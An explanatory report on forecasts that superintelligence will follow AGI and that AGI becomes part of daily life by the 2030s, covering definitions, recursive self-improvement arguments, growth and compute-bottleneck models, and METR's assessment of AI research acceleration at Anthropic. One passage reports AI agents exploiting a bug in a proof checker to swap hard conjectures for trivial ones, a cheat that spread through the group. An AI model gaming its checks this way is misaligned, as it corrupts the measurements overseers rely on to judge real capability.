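# Will superintelligence follow AGI, and could AGI be part of daily life by the 2030s?

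## What is being forecast, and what would count as its coming true

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as a person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far outperforms both individual people and large organisations. Several of the biggest technology companies are trying to build AGI, and researchers have argued for decades about whether ASI would follow it.

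People often make two forecasts together. The superintelligence forecast is that ASI will follow AGI, perhaps within a few years. The everyday-AGI forecast is that by the 2030s AGI will be an ordinary part of life, at work in vehicles, workplaces and city services. The superintelligence forecast is about what AI can do, so a single system could make it true even if the public never used it. The everyday-AGI forecast also requires widespread use, which depends on factories, permits, prices and habits.

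*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, divides the arrival of AGI into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then it enters widely used products and workflows. Finally, its effects on productivity, jobs or national security grow large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

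### The everyday-AGI forecast in a forecaster's own words

In November 2023 Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how AI would have changed life by 2040. Jerome Glenn, executive director of the Millennium Project, which studies possible futures, expected AGI to emerge around the mid-2030s and to "integrate and manage countless artificial narrow intelligence programs in the 2030s". It would manage everything from waste and flood control to "the use of millions of robotic vehicles in the air, land and sea". By 2040, he wrote, automated people-movers would have made free public transport possible in many cities.

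Glenn began the essay with "Ideally", so some of it is a hope. He also wrote that AGI *begins* to manage these programs in the 2030s, and on a literal reading a single pilot project in 2039 would be enough. Because he describes narrow programs driving the vehicles and AGI coordinating those programs, counting robotic vehicles would not tell us whether he was right.

Other forecasters have a different kind of machine in mind. Vivancos (2025), a technology executive writing for the same centre, thought it highly probable that people would build AGI by 2035. He thought it would more likely be a version with a physical body, which he called "E-AGI".

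### AGI, ASI and narrow systems

From here on, this report uses the definitions in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). AGI is a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

To make that bar concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology available in 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 20,000, that means outdoing 200,000 person-years of expert work within a year. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because otherwise they could build an ASI and give it the problem, and no machine could ever be shown to beat them. The gap between AGI and ASI is wide enough that a system equal to human experts across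 the board, but no better, would fall between the two.

Some people use "superintelligence" far more loosely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that US Congress members Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, applies the term to any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matches people is already AGI in DeepMind's sense. Under the bill's definition, the first AGI would therefore also be the first superintelligence, which makes the superintelligence forecast true almost automatically.

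A machine's generality is separate from its skill. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), illustrates this with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else, and the first large language models, which could barely hold a conversation but would attempt almost any topic. A system built for a single domain is narrow, however good it is there. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues don't count AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as ASI.

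A robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver on board, is also narrow. Its software may drive better than most people, but it cannot draft a lease or teach chemistry. A program that times traffic lights is narrower still. Both could be common in a city before anyone had built AGI. A laboratory could also build AGI while every taxi still had a driver, because DeepMind's definition covers only cognitive tasks. The number of robotaxis on the road therefore measures the spread of driving software. It becomes evidence about AGI only if the system that drives the cars or manages the fleet could also do most unrelated mental work. This distinction may become less clear if companies start to build driving software from general models, so a forecaster should decide in advance how to count such cases.

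### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now does work that used to take teams of specialists. Genewein and colleagues list several examples. AI systems have proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches.

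GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored lower on tests of ordinary computer work than on research-level mathematics. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of everyday computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests tasks done by typing commands.

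Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, counts an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts on most mental tasks that need only a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), he judged that a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" met this bar, and called it "Jagged AGI". From one prompt, it turned a small USB keyboard into a games console, without any public instructions that he knew of, and wrote six games for it. When he asked for original research, it chose a question, found the data and estimated that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. It also failed to preregister the study, which he had told it to do.

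Others think AGI already exists. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society points out, and no test is generally accepted. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had answered yes in *Nature* to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* But in October Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that AGI was still two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists the gaps he had named in April: models do not keep learning from experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and still make basic mistakes in reasoning.

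Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, show how hard it is to determine by measurement whether a system is AGI. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the surrounding software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% with the standard software that every developer's model can use. Which score better describes the model depends on whether that kind of memory counts as part of the system or as outside help. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says even a perfect score would not prove AGI, since closed puzzles leave out much of the open-endedness of the real world.

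Much of this disagreement is about where to set the threshold for AGI. Mollick compared the model with experts and found that it almost matched them. By the same evidence, today's best models probably pass a threshold set at the median person's performance on computer tasks. The question remains open because ordinary employees can do work that lasts for weeks and depends on learning along the way, and it isn't clear that models can. Genewein and colleagues take a cautious view, calling current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

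### Turning the forecasts into claims that can fail

A forecast is testable once the forecaster has fixed a definition, a threshold, a place and a date, and has said who will judge the result. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question on when the first "general AI" will appear, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market, uses the same criteria. One unified system has to do all of the following:

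- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to unmask it, with text, images and audio
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on a broad collection of exam questions, with no subject below 75%
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

The list is debatable, but two people who disagree about AGI could both use it and reach the same answer. Its weakness is in the judging, because a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria is enough to settle the question.

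The superintelligence forecast is harder to test, because no one will isolate tens of thousands of experts with 2010 computers for a decade to provide a comparison. A workable substitute might read: *within five years of the date on which an agreed panel declares that AGI exists, one AI system solves at least 16 of 20 listed problems, each within a year.* The panel would choose the problems beforehand from twenty very different fields, such as drug design, logistics and chip manufacture, and would pick only problems that thousands of specialists had already worked on for ten years without success. The work could be done anywhere, including inside a company, as long as the panel can inspect the results.

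This substitute is harder than DeepMind's test in one way, since human experts have failed at every problem on the list and some problems may have no solution. It therefore requires 16 solutions rather than all 20. The problems span many fields so that success in one field isn't mistaken for general ability. The mathematical results of 2026, though extraordinary, would count towards only one or two of the twenty.

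The claim is also a conditional forecast, meaning the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and an 80% chance that ASI follows within five years of it. Multiplying the two gives a 40% chance that both happen on that schedule, with ASI arriving by the end of 2035. The total chance of ASI by then is a little higher, because AGI might instead arrive in 2032 and ASI soon after. Someone can therefore believe that ASI will probably follow AGI quickly and still think it probably won't be here by 2035.

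In the everyday-AGI forecast, "by the 2030s" could mean by the start of 2030 or by the end of 2039. If the forecast has not come true by 31 December 2039, the most generous deadline, it has failed on any reading. The word "ordinary" also needs a numerical threshold suited to the setting.

| Setting | Measure, in a named country | Threshold for "ordinary" |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Share of passenger trips in vehicles with no human driver | 10% |
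| Homes | Share of households that use the system at least once a week | 50% |
| Work | Work the system does by itself, robots included, counted in the hours a person would need, as a share of all working hours | 10% |
| City services | Share of city residents who live where one system directs at least two services, such as traffic and waste collection | 50% |

At the 10% mark, someone who makes three trips a day would ride without a driver about twice a week. A tenth of working hours is four hours in a 40-hour week. At those levels, most people would encounter the technology regularly. Household use takes little effort, and residents don't choose city services individually, so both should have to reach a majority before they are called ordinary. These thresholds are judgement calls, and a forecaster who prefers 25% only has to say so in advance. None of the four measures fully captures normalisation,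 the point at which people use a technology routinely and treat it as unremarkable. Measuring that would require asking people how they see the technology.

Glenn's forecast could then become the claim that *by 31 December 2039, at least half of the residents of US cities with more than a million people live where one AGI system directs both traffic and waste collection.* This could fail because people still run these services, or because narrow programs run them without an AGI directing them.

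### How the definition alone changes the answer

Suppose that in 2039 a fifth of all trips in the United States are in robotaxis whose software can only drive. That is twice the travel threshold. People could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the everyday-AGI forecast came true, because those who count robotaxis as AGI would say it did, while those who use DeepMind's definition would say these trips do not count towards it.

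Under a looser definition, the forecast can come true before the 2030s. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", by which he meant the early large language models. ChatGPT, which runs on such a model, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, as Sarma and colleagues note. By his definition, AGI was becoming part of daily life by early 2023.

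Forecast dates also depend on the definition used. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the "general" AI described above, which also has to build the model car. The gap was much larger in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

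## Why AGI might lead to superintelligence, and what could prevent it

The superintelligence forecast combines three claims: ASI is possible, it will follow AGI, and it will follow quickly. People often defend one claim with an argument for another. The laws of physics may well allow minds far more capable than ours, but it doesn't follow that engineers will build one within five years of AGI. Even if ASI does follow AGI, it might take decades of hard work.

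### The argument from self-improvement

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Good (1966), gives the best-known argument for all three claims. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, so he concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

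Good's conclusion depends on how much better each machine is than the last, and on how long it takes to build. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into premises so that critics could say exactly which one they rejected. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

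1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Each premise has the qualification "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, decisions not to build such systems, and active efforts to stop them. He used "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought "within years" was also a reasonable guess, but his formal argument doesn't depend on it. AI++ is not quite the same as ASI, because he compared it with individuals, not large organisations.

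Chalmers supported the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people could in principle simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. Neither argument shows when human-level AI will arrive, and in 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it before 2040.

The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can improve the method to produce steadily greater intelligence. Brain simulation has the same drawback, since making a simulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning is different, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did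 in 2010. It would still fail if human intelligence were close to the maximum possible, but Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped there.

Most of the dispute is about the amplification premise. That premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. Both sequences begin with a machine that designs a better machine, as Good imagined, but only the constant percentage gains lead to an explosion.

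Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who he said was only somewhat better at design than the average person but helped to create the computer, while the average person created nothing comparable. Thorstad replied in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He also objected that Chalmers confused intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These are good objections to the evidence, but the thesis could still hold until AI reaches superintelligence, which is all the argument requires. Whether it does depends on the returns to AI research.

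### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Self-improvement is only one of the routes that Genewein and colleagues describe. The others are scaling, new paradigms and collectives of agents.

Scaling means continuing to increase computing power, data and the size of models. By one estimate, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. This combines yearly growth factors of 1.5 for chip performance per dollar, 2.5 for spending on chips and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to 11.25. Ten years at the rounded rate would increase effective compute ten-billion-fold. It is unclear how much more capable this would make AI, because each further gain in ability may require far more compute than the last.

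A new paradigm would be a larger break with current methods, such as a different architecture or hardware that works more like a brain. Researchers would probably look for one if scaling stopped working. Nobody can extrapolate a discovery that hasn't happened, so this route is the hardest to forecast.

Groups of AGIs could reach superintelligence even if no single system became much smarter than a person. Millions of AGIs might work together as a company or trade in a market. An AGI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, which would remove many layers of management. But human groups benefit from members who know different things, and it isn't clear how much a million near-identical copies would add to one another's work.

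Recursive improvement can take several forms. AI can write better code and design better chips for its successors. It can also produce data for them to learn from, as AlphaZero did when it mastered chess by playing against itself. Groups of AIs can specialise, then use the resources this saves to grow and specialise further.

These routes can run in parallel, and progress on one helps the others. So even if Good's argument fails, ASI could still follow AGI through larger models or better-organised groups.

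Genewein and colleagues also list advantages of digital minds, which increase with computing power. Digital minds can take in several books within seconds, and more chips let them think faster. They have far larger working memories than humans and can memorise much of the internet. They can move between computers. Anyone with enough hardware can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and the copies can share experience directly. A copy of a digital surgeon would immediately have skills that take a human apprentice years to learn.

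These advantages are a strong reason to expect AI to surpass the human level. The first AGI would already have them, even if its reasoning were no better than the median person's. They are better evidence that ASI will follow AGI than that it will follow quickly, because even a large group of fast, well-informed workers may have to wait for experiments to finish.

### What could slow each route

Genewein and colleagues describe the following obstacles, and say that nobody yet knows which would merely slow progress and which would stop it.

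| Obstacle | Routes it mainly affects | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Scaling, recursive improvement | Simulations, learning by trial and error, carefully selected AI-generated data |
| Money, energy and chip supply cannot keep up | Scaling, collectives, recursive improvement | Income from AI, more efficient hardware and software |
| Large neural networks reach their limits | Scaling | New paradigms |
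| Research gets harder | New paradigms, recursive improvement | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| AI trained on human ideas cannot form new concepts | Scaling, recursive improvement | Learning directly from the physical world, collectives |
| Nobody can measure general ability above the human level | Scaling, recursive improvement | Tests that AI helps to create, open-ended scientific goals |
| A new method shows its worth only at great scale | New paradigms | Theory that helps researchers recognise it early |
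| Larger groups need more coordination | Collectives | Fast communication between agents |
| Experiments and chip-making take time | Recursive improvement | Better choice of experiments, simulation |
| Governments or the public slow development | All four | Economic and military competition |

The most speculative obstacle is the difficulty of forming new concepts, which they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. If they are right, individual systems might stay near the human level on problems that require new concepts, though collectives of them could still surpass human organisations on many other problems through speed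 and numbers. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can go well beyond what people have proved, but most of those results answer questions that people had already posed, so they don't settle whether AI can form the new concepts such problems require.

The measurement problem has already appeared in an experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers but had no power to stop the cheating. A self-improving system that relied on a faulty test could similarly raise its score without becoming more capable.

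### When progress would speed itself up

Economists use a simple growth model to ask whether recursive improvement would accelerate. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can achieve, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant k sets the initial pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A slows progress by about 30% unless effort rises.

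As long as people do the research, R grows only when companies hire more of them. Once AI does the research, better software also means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. In the simplest case, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up only if λ exceeds β. If they are equal, A keeps doubling at a constant pace, and if β is larger, progress slows.

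Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Both examples below start with a six-month doubling. The values of λ and β are illustrative, not measured.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 times | 1.2 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | About 3 months | About 30 months |
| Time for ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase | 3.7 years | 12.8 years |
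| What happens in the long run | A becomes infinite after about 7.5 years | A keeps rising, ever more slowly |

The 7.5 years is the sum of an endless series of doubling times, starting at six months, with each 0.933 times as long as the last: six months divided by (1 − 0.933) is about 90 months. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so some limit would stop the process before then. But even an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense can take most of a decade. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, the same explosion would take 15 months. Forecasting whether ASI will follow quickly therefore requires the initial pace as well as the two exponents.

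ASI could also arrive in the slowing case. Nobody knows how many doublings of A separate AGI from ASI, but if it took ten, ASI would arrive about 13 years after AGI, even without any acceleration.

A 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Chalmers, makes an early argument for a very fast explosion that is an extreme case of this model. In the essay, AI researchers double their own speed after two years, again after one more year, again after another six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. This happens when λ is 1 (extra effort is never wasted) and β is 0 (ideas never get harder to find). Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

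### The computing bottleneck

AIs doing research would need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. How much more research could companies do if they had unlimited AI labour but no additional chips for experiments?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Above 1, they are substitutes, so clever researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing their experiments carefully. Below 1, they are complements, and each is of little use without enough of the other.

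Suppose that labour L and experimental compute K have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The standard formula for research input is then 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L). If both begin at 1, research input is also 1. With the same compute, ten times the labour raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times the labour raises it to 1.98. It can never exceed 2, however many AI researchers are added. With λ at 0.6, progress would be at most about 1.5 times as fast, and that gain would then gradually disappear as research became more difficult.

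Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion driven by software alone, with all hardware fixed. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion still requires λ to exceed β. At an elasticity of exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With equal weights, a λ of 0.6 becomes 0.3, and the accelerating example in the table would slow down instead. If the inputs are complements, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

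They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee. They got two contradictory answers:

- **Counting raw computing power:** an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.
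- **Counting experiments close to the size of the largest models:** an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The estimates disagree because computing became much cheaper while the largest models became much bigger. The price of a unit of computing power fell relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of spending fell, as would be expected if they could replace labour with compute. But the cost of one experiment at the scale of the latest model rose faster than wages, so the same fall in labour's share suggests that companies could not replace these experiments with labour.

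Which of these results to trust depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. If they do, raw computing power is the better measure, and clever AI researchers could get around a shortage of chips. If the value of important ideas becomes clear only at full scale, the shortage is a severe bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu's data cannot settle this, because they had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not change the elasticities, but a ratio that shifted over time could make both wrong. The ratio is uncertain, since Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

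Even a severe bottleneck would stop an explosion only while the supply of chips stayed fixed, and companies are adding chips quickly. If labour and compute are strong complements, AI research effort would eventually grow about as fast as the supply of experimental compute. That could still lead to ASI, but progress would be limited by how fast data centres can be built, which is much slower than copying software.

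### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the whole loop by finding the point at which AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1.

The return to research equals λ divided by β. One estimate compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with that of research inputs. Each has roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1.

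Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to an AI model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single number.

The remaining quantity is how much each additional point increases research effort. Given the other two values, it must be at least 15%, because the loop continues only if doubling efficiency roughly doubles research effort, and 4.5 gains of 15% nearly do that.

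The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If Anthropic's engineers went from no speed-up to the fourfold speed-up they later reported in a survey, the gain was 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain may be even smaller. Meeting the threshold would have required AI to make research more than nine times as productive over those 16 points.

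The 9% estimate is below the threshold for both of the returns to research considered above. With the exponents from the accelerating example, the ratio of λ to β is 1.2 and the threshold falls to about 13%. With those from the slowing example, the ratio is 0.7 and the threshold rises to 22%. However, the estimate is an average for a period when AI was rapidly becoming more useful to researchers, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it was getting stronger and might soon do so.

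Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. If AI can improve one part of the training process but not another, the unimproved part will eventually use nearly all of the remaining resources, and further improvements to the first part will hardly matter. Some components also have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, neither human nor AI researchers can more than double that.

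An acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and those skills may be enough to make algorithms more efficient. Progress could then speed up in these fields while AI remained much weaker at tasks with slow or ambiguous feedback, such as running a hospital. Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that an explosion in programming ability would matter only if other abilities rose with it. A narrow explosion would not be enough to produce ASI, which must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. It might still help produce ASI if the more efficient algorithms included ways to learn from much less data.

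Revenue could make the loop stronger than this calculation implies, because more capable AI earns more and companies can spend the income on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect out of their estimate, partly because they expect it to work more slowly.

### Thorstad's objections to sustained acceleration

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI might reach roughly human intelligence. He denies that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Even if he is right, ASI could still follow AGI, but more slowly.

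Thorstad begins by arguing that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion, because rapid growth is common but usually levels off. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad therefore wants strong evidence for scenarios such as one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity after 18. This is a fair demand of anyone who predicts an explosion within months, but it has less force against a forecast of ASI within ten or twenty years, which doesn't require infinite growth or continual acceleration.

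Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours, by moving computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more. Thorstad answers that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it will return however many researchers work on them.

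Under the growth model, Thorstad's own example suggests that rising difficulty alone need not prevent an explosion. At one doubling every two years, chips improved more than two-million-fold over those 43 years, so each doubling required only about 15% more research effort than the one before. If every doubling in chip performance had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously. But AI software seems to offer much poorer returns than chips did. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, research inputs have had to double for each doubling in efficiency, so any other weakness in the loop could prevent an explosion.

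Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can halt an explosion. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the rest not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. That would still fit a decade of AI research into a year. A bottleneck that limits the gain to a factor of two, as in the example with fixed compute, would weaken the case for an explosion far more. So the objection depends on how large the unimproved part is, and the evidence on computing power is too weak to settle that.

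Physical limits are a further problem. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and they cannot keep shrinking. Chalmers agreed that physics must eventually stop the growth of intelligence, but saw little reason to think that the human brain is near that limit. Better hardware has also contributed least to the recent growth in effective compute. If chips stopped improving, the other two factors in the estimate by Genewein and colleagues, spending and algorithms, would still raise effective compute 7.5-fold a year. Spending is the greater worry, because it cannot grow 2.5-fold a year indefinitely. If it stopped growing too, only the threefold annual gain from algorithms would remain.

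His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

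This is a strong argument against treating computing power as a direct measure of intelligence, but it does not show that the feedback loop is weak, because intelligence has no natural unit. The Epoch index also rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of compute, yet in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues an explosion is still possible if each point adds enough to research. Rescaling the index could make the same progress look exponential without changing the strength of the loop. That strength depends on how much more AI research gets done when models improve, and the best evidence on this comes from inside the companies that build them.

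## How to read the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff studied internal data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, and its findings led a number of forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner.

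METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. METR's staff wrote that they would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. This matters because a company that starts behind can improve quickly just by catching up, and a forecast of ASI depends more on how fast the world's best models improve than on how fast one company does.

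Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

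### What the index measures

Anthropic adapted its index from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method called item response theory. The method assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each test, then looks for the values that best explain all the scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

The number s measures how sharply a test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a model whose ability is 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 30 points above should score 95%. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests.

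According to hugobowne's online notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic's version of the index draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly its own. Few results connect the two sets, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index includes more coding and more tasks that a model does on its own, and that mathematics influences Epoch's more at the top end.

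METR warned that Anthropic's index may exaggerate real improvement because it concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. Scores could therefore rise much faster than a model's ability to choose a promising research direction.

METR's own tests show this gap. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer, more open-ended tasks. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks, but when METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

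Data from inside other companies point the same way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimated the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a person would need. For real work, it was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on capability indexes were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The choice of person could explain up to a tenfold difference, since METR times generally skilled programmers and a specialist may be far quicker. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

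The 1.9 figure may also be too low. METR pointed out that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had at times understated how quickly AI's practical effects were growing.

### Which evidence deserves the most weight

A capability index is the best evidence on overall pace because it measures the result of the research, though it can't show what caused it. Randomised trials are better at showing cause, but they cover individual tasks and quickly go out of date. Code output is weaker evidence because more code doesn't necessarily mean more research, and self-reports are weaker still.

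In METR's best-known trial, run in early 2025, researchers randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. AI slowed the developers down by 19%, yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI's effect in 2026, but the trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

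METR could not simply repeat the trial in 2026. According to Thomas Kwa of METR, developers had become so unwilling to work without AI that a randomised comparison was no longer possible. Respondents to a METR survey reported a roughly twofold gain. Developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests that it helps them, but doesn't show how much. A future trial might overcome this reluctance by withholding only the newest model.

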